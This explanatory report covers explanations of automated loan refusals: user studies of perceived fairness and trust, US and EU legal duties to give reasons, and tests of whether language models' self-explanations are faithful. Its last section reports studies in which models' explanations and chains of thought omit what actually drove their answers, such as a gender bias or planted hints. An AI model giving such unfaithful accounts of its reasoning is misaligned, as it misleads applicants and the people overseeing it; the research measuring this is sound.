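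Listing the factors did not significantly raise perceived informational fairness, but each later addition did. No single addition made a significant difference to perceived trustworthiness, though adding importance came close to significance. Only combined additions made a significant difference, such as giving both factors and importance instead of no explanation. The last column probably understates how many people wanted more, because the researchers counted anyone who left the question blank as satisfied.

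What people asked for changed as they learned more:

- With no explanation, they mostly wanted to know why the company had refused the loan and what its criteria were.
- With the factors, they asked why the company used these and not others, such as the number of earlier loans. Some wanted to know how much each factor counted and in which direction.
- With the ranking as well, they asked what thresholds an applicant had to meet and why the factors came in this order.
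- With the counterfactuals too, nobody asked for the reason for the refusal any more. Some still wanted the thresholds, or asked why a suggested change would help, for instance why the company would lend more readily for a house in a rural area.

Trust rose less than informational fairness, perhaps because the explanations also revealed things that people disliked. Many objected to gender as a factor, and some took its presence on the list as a sign of bad intent. Others felt better when they saw that it ranked last. A statistical model of the ratings is consistent with this account. The path from the amount of information to informational fairness had a strength of 0.37, and the path from informational fairness to trust 0.78, for an indirect effect of 0.37 × 0.78 = 0.29. The direct path from information to trust was −0.09, so the total effect was 0.20. Among people who felt equally well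 informed, those who had seen more information trusted the system slightly less. But participants gave both ratings at the same time, so the model doesn't show that feeling informed caused the trust.

### Type, amount and scope

The experiment doesn't show which type of explanation works best, because each group saw everything the previous group saw, plus something more. The fourth group's high ratings may be due to the counterfactuals or simply to having more information. A group that saw only counterfactuals would have helped to separate the two. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) had planned such a group in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, but left it out of their pilot with 58 people, and the larger experiment did not include it either.

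The ranking was also global, while the counterfactuals were local. Credit history came first even for a refused applicant whose credit history was good, so participants could not learn from the ranking why the model had turned him down. The counterfactuals may have raised the ratings because they concerned the individual applicant, and a local importance explanation, such as Ana's contributions, might have raised them as much. One participant thought it odd that the length of the loan ranked so low when changing it would have led to approval. Both can be true, but readers may see a contradiction.

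A smaller problem with the first step is that only the groups that saw explanations learned that a computer had made the decision. This may matter because people judge the same explanation differently depending on who they think gave it. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, showed 196 people all three types of explanation together and told them that either a computer or a human had refused the loan. Ratings of informational fairness were significantly higher for the computer (3.68 on average) than for the human (3.47), but trust did not differ significantly. The small rise from 2.71 to 2.93 in the main experiment may therefore be partly due to the mention of a computer.

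### Testing each type alone

Binns and colleagues avoided the problem of accumulating information by giving each explanation separately. So did Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*. Both teams used the same four types, none of them a plain list of factors. For Ana, they might look like this, with an invented customer and an invented percentage in the last two rows:

| Type | Example |
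|---|---|
| Input influence (importance-based) | "Missed payments: −16. Income: −10. Loan: +5." |
| Sensitivity (counterfactual) | "With an income of 59, you would have got the loan." |
| Similar case | "An earlier customer with an income of 41 and three missed payments did not repay." |
| Group statistics | "Of our customers with three missed payments, 30 per cent did not repay." |

Binns and colleagues first divided 325 people into five groups, one for each type of explanation and one without explanations. Each participant read the stories of 12 people who had received bad news, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. The type of explanation made little difference to how fair the process seemed or whether the outcome seemed deserved. The researchers then showed another 65 people all four types, in stories where four lenders or insurers had turned down the same person and each explained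 its decision differently. This time the type affected people's judgements, and explanations based on similar cases did worst, most consistently in comparison with counterfactuals.

In interviews, one participant objected to explanations based on similar cases because another person's failure might have had causes that did not apply to the applicant. The same participant approved of a refusal that came with a counterfactual because it gave the applicant alternatives. It is less clear why such differences should appear only when people compare the types directly. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see the same type stop noticing it and attend to the case. Most applicants get one letter from one bank, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to how they would react, although someone who applies to several lenders may well compare explanations.

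People who compare explanations seem to want more than one type. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 58 people five explanations of a refused home loan. A combination of input influence and counterfactuals was the favourite, with 43 per cent of the votes. The importance ranking, input influence, the similar case and the counterfactual each got between 12 and 16 per cent. When participants chose the explanations they found most understandable, the counterfactual on its own came last. The combination also contained the most information, so, as with the result from Schoeffer and colleagues, the preference may reflect the amount of information rather than the types of explanation.

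All these participants read about unfavourable decisions, and the outcome itself may affect judgements more than any explanation does. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment that compared the four types in the table with a fifth, based on the results of an audit. The explanations generally improved understanding, but judgements of fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable. If this applies to lending, a bank that gives reasons only to the people it refuses is unlikely to persuade many of them that the decision was fair by using a better type of explanation.

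### Noticing an unfair model

Higher ratings are welcome only if the system deserves them. Schoeffer and colleagues did not test this, but they say that more explanation of an untrustworthy system should ideally make people feel better informed and trust it less. If trust rises anyway, the explanations are encouraging people to rely on a system they should question.

Dodge and colleagues came closer to such a test. They trained a simple model to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using American court data with a known bias against black defendants. They then trained a second version on data altered to reduce the bias. The model's weight for race fell from 0.177 to −0.036, where 0 would mean no effect. Each of 160 participants judged six predictions by one version, with one of the four types of explanation. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have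 changed the biased version's prediction.

On average, people rated the biased version as less fair than the corrected one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. Explanations of individual predictions (counterfactuals and similar cases) exposed this difference between cases better than global explanations (input influence and group statistics). This makes sense, because race decided only 23 of about a thousand test cases in the biased model, all close to the threshold, and a global explanation does not single them out.

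Counterfactuals exposed these cases most clearly, by stating that a defendant of another race would have got a different prediction. But only participants who already thought it unfair to use race rated the biased version as less fair than the corrected one. About a third considered using race fair or were neutral, and their ratings did not show this difference. The finding is somewhat fragile, because each combination of model and explanation had only 20 participants, and the effect specific to counterfactuals was statistically significant only when the researchers took participants' earlier opinions into account.

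Input influence and group statistics also gave extra confidence to people who already trusted machine learning, even though these explanations were worse at revealing which predictions depended on race. A factor with little weight overall can still decide the cases near the threshold, as race did here. The people in the loan experiment who felt better because gender ranked last may also have been wrongly reassured.

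The counterfactuals in the loan experiment could not have corrected that mistake. Schoeffer and colleagues varied only five factors, such as income and the size of the loan, which researchers had said in a survey that people could change. Gender was not among them, so no counterfactual would have mentioned it even if it had decided the case. Dodge and colleagues tried changing every feature, including race. Considering only changes that people can make removes the explanations most likely to lower an undeserved rating.

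### Explanations without content

If people trust a system more just because it offers an explanation, the content may hardly matter. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this with a pretend nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They took the idea from an older experiment in which a person asked others at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if the person gave no reason, 94 per cent if the person said they were in a rush, and 93 per cent if the person said only that they had to make copies.

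The app asked for personal details and then recommended meals. Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty explanations, such as that the app needed the details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten saw real explanations of how the app used the details to calculate nutritional needs and how certain each recommendation was.

| People out of 10 who | No explanation | Empty | Real |
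|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that they understood how it had processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad it recommended | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The salad recommendation tested reliance, meaning whether people act on a system's advice. Participants were choosing meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, so following the app meant overruling her. Ana's bank could write a similarly empty explanation: "We refused your application because it did not meet our system's requirements." Based on these results, she might trust the bank more because of it, and even believe she understood the decision.

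The groups were tiny, though. If the empty explanations had no effect on the choice of meal, all four people who chose salad in the first two groups would still be in the same group about 9 per cent of the time. All the participants also had a background in information technology, and they risked only a poor lunch. Real explanations had some advantage, since six people who saw them strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three who saw empty ones. In the loan experiment, a list of factors with real content raised trust by only 0.09 points, so adding just any text is evidently not enough to raise trust much.

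Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found the opposite effect with "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but do not describe what the system does. Participants had to say whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. They tended to go with their own intuition, and those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none. People can form an opinion about a song more easily than about someone's nutritional needs or risk of default, so they may be most open to a bad explanation when they have no judgement of their own to compare it with.

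Judging an explanation by whether it sounds sensible can also make people trust a system too little. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image-recognition experiment underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, whatever accuracy they had observed. People could likewise lose trust in an accurate credit model that relies on unfamiliar patterns if the bank explained it faithfully, which would give the bank a reason to prefer explanations that sound familiar.

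Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. This would have improved the loan experiment by showing how much of the rise in ratings came from the explanations' content.

### Explanations and the right to appeal

Even a good explanation may do less for people's sense of fairness than the chance to challenge the decision. In their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues had 267 people read about Kim, who had been refused a bank loan for a house or a holiday. Some participants saw only the information the bank had requested. Others also saw counterfactuals and how much each factor had counted. The researchers separately varied whether an employee checked uncertain decisions and whether Kim could appeal.

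The explanations raised ratings of informational fairness. The right to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness, but checks by an employee had no detectable effect on them. When the researchers used both kinds of fairness to predict how fair people found the decision process overall, procedural fairness had a weight of 0.87 and informational fairness 0.27. A bank that wants applicants to think it fair might therefore gain more from an appeals procedure than from better letters. Even with an appeal, however, people's ratings of whether Kim had a voice in the process stayed negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the kind of appeal.

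People also need suitable information to make an appeal worthwhile. Yurrita interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and found that they wanted help making sense of decisions, support in contesting them, and clarity about who was responsible. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that researchers should study how explanations affect perceived fairness in connection with this right to contest, and that people need to know why an organisation built and adopted the system. For Ben, that would include the bank's reasons for the district rule. He might give a higher rating to a letter that told him to earn 3,000 dollars more, but he could not use that letter to challenge the rule.

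## Which content the law requires

What Ben can learn about the district rule depends partly on the law. Some statutes entitle a refused applicant only to the main reasons for the decision. Others require the lender to disclose all the data it used, or allow it to describe what would have changed the result.

### American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender that refuses Ana has to notify her within 30 days of receiving her complete application. It must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender may not simply say that an applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Ana's bank therefore could not give its "system's requirements" as the reason for refusing her.

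This duty requires factor-based content. The lender must name the principal reasons, but it need not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant. It still has to measure the factors' importance internally, since it may not leave out a principal reason.

The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If Ana's score had been high enough but an employee had refused her after reading her file, the letter would have to give the employee's reasons. When a lender relies on a credit score from a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles the applicant to that score and the key factors that lowered it. Under the CFPB commentary, these factors do not replace the reasons for the refusal, so American law requires separate explanations for the score and the decision.

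The rules fit complex models less well. Lenders may choose reasons by any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the commentary's methods, which compare an applicant's points on each factor with an average. But a neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so it is hard to say what SHAP's results should be similar to.

### Guidance on AI models in 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars about this problem. Circular 2022-03 dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 told lenders that they could not tick reasons on the CFPB's sample forms unless those were the specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily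 final" while the CFPB reviews its guidance.

The regulation and its official commentary remain in force. They require specific reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so a lender that ticks the box for an inaccurate reason breaks the rule, whatever kind of model it uses.

The trade magazine National Mortgage Professional reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on complex algorithms on May 5, 2026. The magazine may have confused this with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which has nearly the same number and covers the same subject. Either way, the duty the article describes comes from the regulation.

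Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. One of them removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be illegal because it hurt a protected group more than others, even if the lender did not intend this. Ben can still learn from his letter that his address was a main reason, but he can no longer challenge the district rule under Regulation B just by showing that it mostly affects one ethnic minority.

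Colorado will soon require more disclosure. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This is also factor-based content, but it doesn't leave out factors as a short list can, so Ana would see her address in it. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection.

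### European rules for recommendations and rankings

Two EU laws require importance-based content, though neither covers loan refusals. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that recommend content or products, such as social networks, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. This includes the criteria that matter most and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". Platforms must also describe any options users have to change the parameters.

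Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation requires platforms to tell the businesses they rank, such as hotels on a booking site, the main parameters that determine the ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines have similar duties towards the websites they rank. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws cover much of what it covers.

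Both laws call for global explanations, since a platform's terms are the same for everyone. A hotel can learn from them that guest reviews count more than price, but not why it dropped to the third page last week. The laws also require reasons for each factor's importance, which an importance score doesn't give. If Ana's bank had to meet the same standard, it would have to explain why it deducts as many as 8 points for a missed payment, perhaps because missed payments were the best predictor of default among its past customers.

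France has a rule for individual cases, but only for decisions by public bodies. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a person can ask which data an algorithm processed and which parameters it applied to her situation, with their weights where appropriate. If a public housing fund had used the bank's formula to refuse Ana, she could have asked for the weight of each missed payment, which is 8 points.

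### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the most important European law for a private lender's automated decisions. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation, partly because only the GDPR's preamble mentions an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that it was in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

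The case began when a mobile telephone operator refused a customer (CK in the judgment) a contract for 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, the company told her that it had applied "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The company's statement about importance therefore could not explain the refusal, and it may not have described the calculation that led to the refusal.

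An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had to tell her more or at least justify its silence. The company gave her nothing further, and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that she should receive at least:

- her personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
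- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account. With equivalent information, Ana could have reconstructed her bank's whole model.

The CJEU instead held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how the company used them. Sending a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. If the calculation behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described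 to CK, the company must explain the difference.

The judgment also says that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This comes close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, but it is a suggestion to one national court about one kind of profiling and does not oblige every lender to provide counterfactuals.

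The judgment also leaves open how many counterfactuals a person should get. A counterfactual about Ana's income would not mention her address, but the judgment requires that people understand which of their data a company used. A careful lender would therefore probably combine a list of the data with one or more counterfactuals. A separate part of Article 15 gives Ana access to the data themselves, so she could check them for errors.

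Some lenders buy scores from an agency, as the telephone operator did. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* describes an earlier CJEU ruling on this arrangement, involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that calculating a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it and a low score almost always leads to a refusal. Otherwise the agency could say it only prepared the decision, and the duties attached to automated decisions would not apply to the calculation. But if a bank employee weighed Ana's score against other evidence and reached an independent conclusion, this GDPR right might not apply.

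### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act could help in such a case, because Article 86 also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. The article applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

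The "main elements" are probably the principal factors, though the Act does not specify whether an explanation must include their weights. The system's role is a different kind of content from all three types of explanation. Learning about it could show Ana whether the score settled her case or an employee could have overruled it, which she could not learn from a list, ranking or counterfactual.

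Lenders will probably have to comply with Article 86 from December 2, 2027, although an applicant might argue that the right exists already. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 has passed. But the article depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which were also postponed.

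### What each rule would give Ana

| Rule | Required content | Possible answer to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Factor-based: principal reasons | "Missed payments, income." |
| Colorado's law | Factor-based: all the data used | "Income 40, loan 15, three missed payments, address in a flagged district." |
| Digital Services Act and Platform-to-Business Regulation, if they covered loans | Importance-based and global, with reasons | "Missed payments count most, because they best predicted default among past customers." |
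| GDPR | The data used and how; a counterfactual may help | "We calculated a score from your income, loan, missed payments and address. With an income of 59, you would have got the loan." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Role of the system and main elements | "We refuse every application that the model scores below 50. The main elements were your missed payments and income." |

Only the answers under Colorado's law and the GDPR mention her address. Neither answer would have to include the fact that the bank deducts points for her address when a loan exceeds 25.

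### Trade secrets and gaming

Lenders have two main reasons for keeping such details secret. The first is that competitors could copy the model. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The bank's formula might well qualify, but the fact that a lender looks at income is very unlikely to.

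Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU ruled that a country may not impose such a general rule. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

But the procedure is slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the European judgment, and the Vienna court still had to apply that judgment to her case. Few people would fight so long over a contract for 10 euros a month, so a bank that overstates its need for secrecy can expect most applicants to give up.

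The second reason is gaming, which means changing one's data to get a better result without becoming a better risk. The Platform-to-Business Regulation does not require platforms to reveal their algorithms, or information that would with reasonable certainty enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. A hotel may learn that reviews count heavily, but the platform does not have to reveal how it detects fake ones.

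A lender's risk of gaming depends on which details it discloses. If Ben knew that the district deduction applied only above 25, he could borrow 25 now and apply for another 5 next month. If Ana learns that missed payments count against her, she can only respond by paying on time, which is what the bank wants. Gaming therefore seems a fair reason to withhold some exact limits, but a poor reason to hide that an address matters. The bank could also add Ben's two loans together when it applies the limit, so that splitting them wouldn't avoid the deduction.

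### What legal experts thought of the explanations

Legal texts do not settle whether the output of a particular method is good enough. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) put this question to specialists in the GDPR and AI. They contacted about thirty specialists, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. Participants took the role of a bank's internal legal adviser and judged explanations of automatic loan refusals by a model trained on German credit data.

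Everyone saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the individual applicant, a table of two counterfactuals from DiCE, or a pair of rules from a method called LORE. One LORE rule gives conditions that led to the refusal and the other gives conditions for an approval. The experts' ratings differed according to what the applicant wanted to do with the explanation:

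| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Adequate for contesting the decision? | Adequate for checking that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided | Mostly no |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
| LORE rules | 4 | No or unsure | Divided |

The experts preferred local explanations to global ones, but generally found all four hard to understand and incomplete. One thought the counterfactuals would please a customer who wanted to reapply, but she could not see how they would help her assess the risk of discrimination. The CJEU has said that the right of access should let people verify that a company processes their data lawfully. A lender that relies on counterfactuals alone may therefore help an applicant contest a refusal without letting them verify this.

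There were so few participants that one or two different experts could have changed several of these results. The methods were also presented in different forms, so the ratings do not separate the effect of content from that of presentation. The answers did not differ noticeably according to whether the model had been right or wrong about the applicant.

In the questionnaires, the experts generally saw no conflict between the explanations and the bank's interests, such as its intellectual property. In the interviews, one participant saw no competitive risk for the bank, while another saw "conflicts in many dimensions".

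### Rules about presentation

Several participants found the SHAP charts confusing, and one suggested that plain text would be easier for an average customer. The GDPR does not require one format over the other. Article 12 requires information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language, and under the preamble, companies should also use visualisation where appropriate. The Digital Services Act and the Platform-to-Business Regulation require plain and intelligible language, and the AI Act requires explanations to be clear.

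Such rules can also limit content. The CJEU rejected the complex formula because people would not understand it, even though it contains more information than any summary. Ana's bank might argue that its customers could follow its two-line formula, but sending the formula with an explanation in words would be safer.

Regulation B is more specific about the medium. Most lenders must notify consumers of a refusal in writing. If Ana applied by telephone, the bank would have to ask for her name and address to send her the notice. It could give its reasons orally if she asked for them later, but would have to tell her that she could also have them in writing. Only a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give both the notice and the reasons orally.

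## The three types when a language model explains itself

Ana's bank could replace its formula with a language model, ask it whether to lend to her, and then ask it for the reasons to put in her letter. The model could write a factor-based, importance-based or counterfactual explanation equally fluently. SHAP and counterfactual search programs get their results by running the credit model, but a language model writes its explanation like any other text, so the explanation may not reflect what produced the answer.

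### Checking an explanation by editing the application

Suppose the language model refuses Ana's loan and writes one explanation of each type:

- factor-based: "I considered the income, the size of the loan and the missed payments."
- importance-based: "The missed payments counted most, and the income came second."
- counterfactual: "With an income of 50, I would have approved the loan."

The bank can check all three by changing one detail of the application and running the model again. Language models may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so it is safer to run each version many times and count the refusals. These results are invented:

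| Version of Ana's application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 90 |
| One missed payment instead of three | 30 |
| Address in another district | 40 |
| Income of 50 instead of 40 | 70 |
| Loan of 10 instead of 15 | 90 |

The list of factors left out the address, which mattered a lot. The ranking put the right factor first, but the address should have come second. The counterfactual is misleading because the model still usually refuses Ana when her income is 50. Changing the loan size made no difference here, though a larger change might have.

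Each run has to start in a new session. Otherwise, as Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, a chat model may reverse its answer only because someone asked for a reversal earlier in the conversation.

### Factors that the explanation leaves out

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used such edits to test whether language models' explanations name the factors that influenced their answers. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age and skills but never gender.

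For their main tests, they had a second language model pick out the concepts in each question, such as a person's wealth or behaviour, and write versions with one concept removed or changed. They then compared two numbers for each concept:

> actual effect = average shift in the model's answers when the concept changes
>
> stated effect = share of explanations that present the concept as an influence
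>
> faithfulness = correlation between actual and stated effects

They measured the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if no answer's probability changes and grows as the probabilities change more. A faithfulness of 1 would mean that the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects.

| | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
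| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each kind had only 30 questions, so the scores are uncertain. GPT-3.5's score on social bias, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00. All three models have since been replaced by newer ones.

The individual cases are more informative than the scores. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping at a bake sale, and the low-income man asked for help with the measurements. The models had to say which man was generally incompetent. All three almost always answered that it was impossible to tell, and the two GPT models gave the ambiguity of the question as their reason. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but the GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth must therefore have contributed to their caution,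 probably because safety training discourages judgements about social groups, a reason missing from their explanations.

GPT-3.5 scored highest on these questions, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. A bank that chose its model by this score alone could therefore end up with the more harmful kind of omission.

The medical questions show the same problem without any social bias. In a case about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, and none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

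### Hints in the chain of thought

Many newer models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Like an explanation written afterwards, this text can leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting hints in multiple-choice questions and checking whether the chain of thought mentioned them. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

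Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, for instance by claiming that a Stanford professor believed it. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Models acknowledged hints about illicit access to the answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but hints claiming that they had already given the hinted answer only 35.5 per cent of the time.

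DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent this time, almost twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the criterion for an acknowledgement was broader. The criterion matters a lot, since for the professor hint one method of classifying the texts gave an average of 53.9 per cent and another 97.3 per cent. This makes the percentages hard to compare between studies, but every model in both studies failed to mention some of the hints that influenced it.

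A customer would probably see only the final answer, where mentions of the hint are much rarer. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so many of them may simply have given it without an explanation.

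Planted hints are artificial, since an applicant's file seldom contains a professor's opinion. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without hints. Models trained to reason at length were faithful more often than others, but not always.

### Lists of important words

Madsen and colleagues had earlier tested importance-based explanations and counterfactuals with versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral that have long been superseded. To test importance-based explanations, they asked a model to list the words it needed to judge, for example, whether a film review was positive. They then blanked out those words and asked the model to classify the review again in a new session, allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the model could still classify the review, the list was unfaithful. In another version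 of the test, the model itself blanked out the important words. To test counterfactuals, they asked a model to edit the review so that its own verdict would be reversed, and then to judge the edited text in a new session.

The most faithful type depended on the model and the task. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral and blanked-out texts for Falcon 40B. The lists from the largest Llama 2 were faithful on two of the four tasks, but not on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not generally trust such explanations. They acknowledged that a model that failed a check might have given a faithful explanation if prompted differently.

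*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same three styles of explanation and mostly the same checks. But blanking out all the listed words at once can't confirm their ranking, and a model that listed every word in the review would pass this check. To find out whether Ana's missed payments counted more than her income, the bank has to change each one separately, as in the invented test above.

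### Counterfactuals that miss the threshold

A counterfactual is the easiest type to check, because it describes an application that the bank can submit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also tested whether models can find the smallest change that reverses their own answer. They used questions with two to four features, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earns more than $50,000. They ran each model on every combination of values, so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

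The seven models included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which now have successors. The researchers first asked for any counterfactual, and then separately for the smallest change that would alter the decision.

| Average over the seven models | Any counterfactual | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the model's answer (income questions) | 97% | 36% |
| Was exactly the smallest sufficient change (all questions) | 3% | 15% |

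When the researchers set no conditions, the models usually changed far too much. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than 1.5 million dollars, o3 chose the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46 per cent of cases. This is like telling Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 200. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. This is worse for an applicant, because Ana might raise her income to the stated figure and be refused again.

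Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for these failures. Most of the failed counterfactuals from Llama 3.3 still failed when the researchers reworded the original question in 50 ways, so random variation was not the main cause. Arithmetic was not the main cause either, at least for the best models, since o3 always identified the closest of four alternatives in a separate test. The researchers also read 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no attempt to predict the model's own answer to the altered question. The model often treated the task as a question about some other model. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

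A newer paper, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), reports more encouraging results for ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models edited film reviews, or pairs of sentences in which one might follow from the other. The share of edits that reversed a model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and most edits stayed close to the original text.

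The two results are compatible. Anyone can guess that replacing "terrible" with "great" will change the verdict on a film, whereas finding the lowest income that would reverse a refusal requires knowing the particular model's threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how similar the edited text was to the original, and did not find the smallest edit that would have worked.

Researchers found that prompts can make explanations look better than they are. When they asked models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but fewer of them reversed the model's answer.

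For a loan decision, the bank could run a counterfactual search program on the language model instead of relying on the model's own guess.

### Predicting answers to related questions

The checks so far test particular claims in an explanation. Counterfactual simulatability is a broader test of whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose the language model says it refused Ana's application because three missed payments are too many for someone on her income. A reader then predicts whether it would accept an applicant with the same income and one missed payment. If readers predict better with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains useful information about the model's behaviour.

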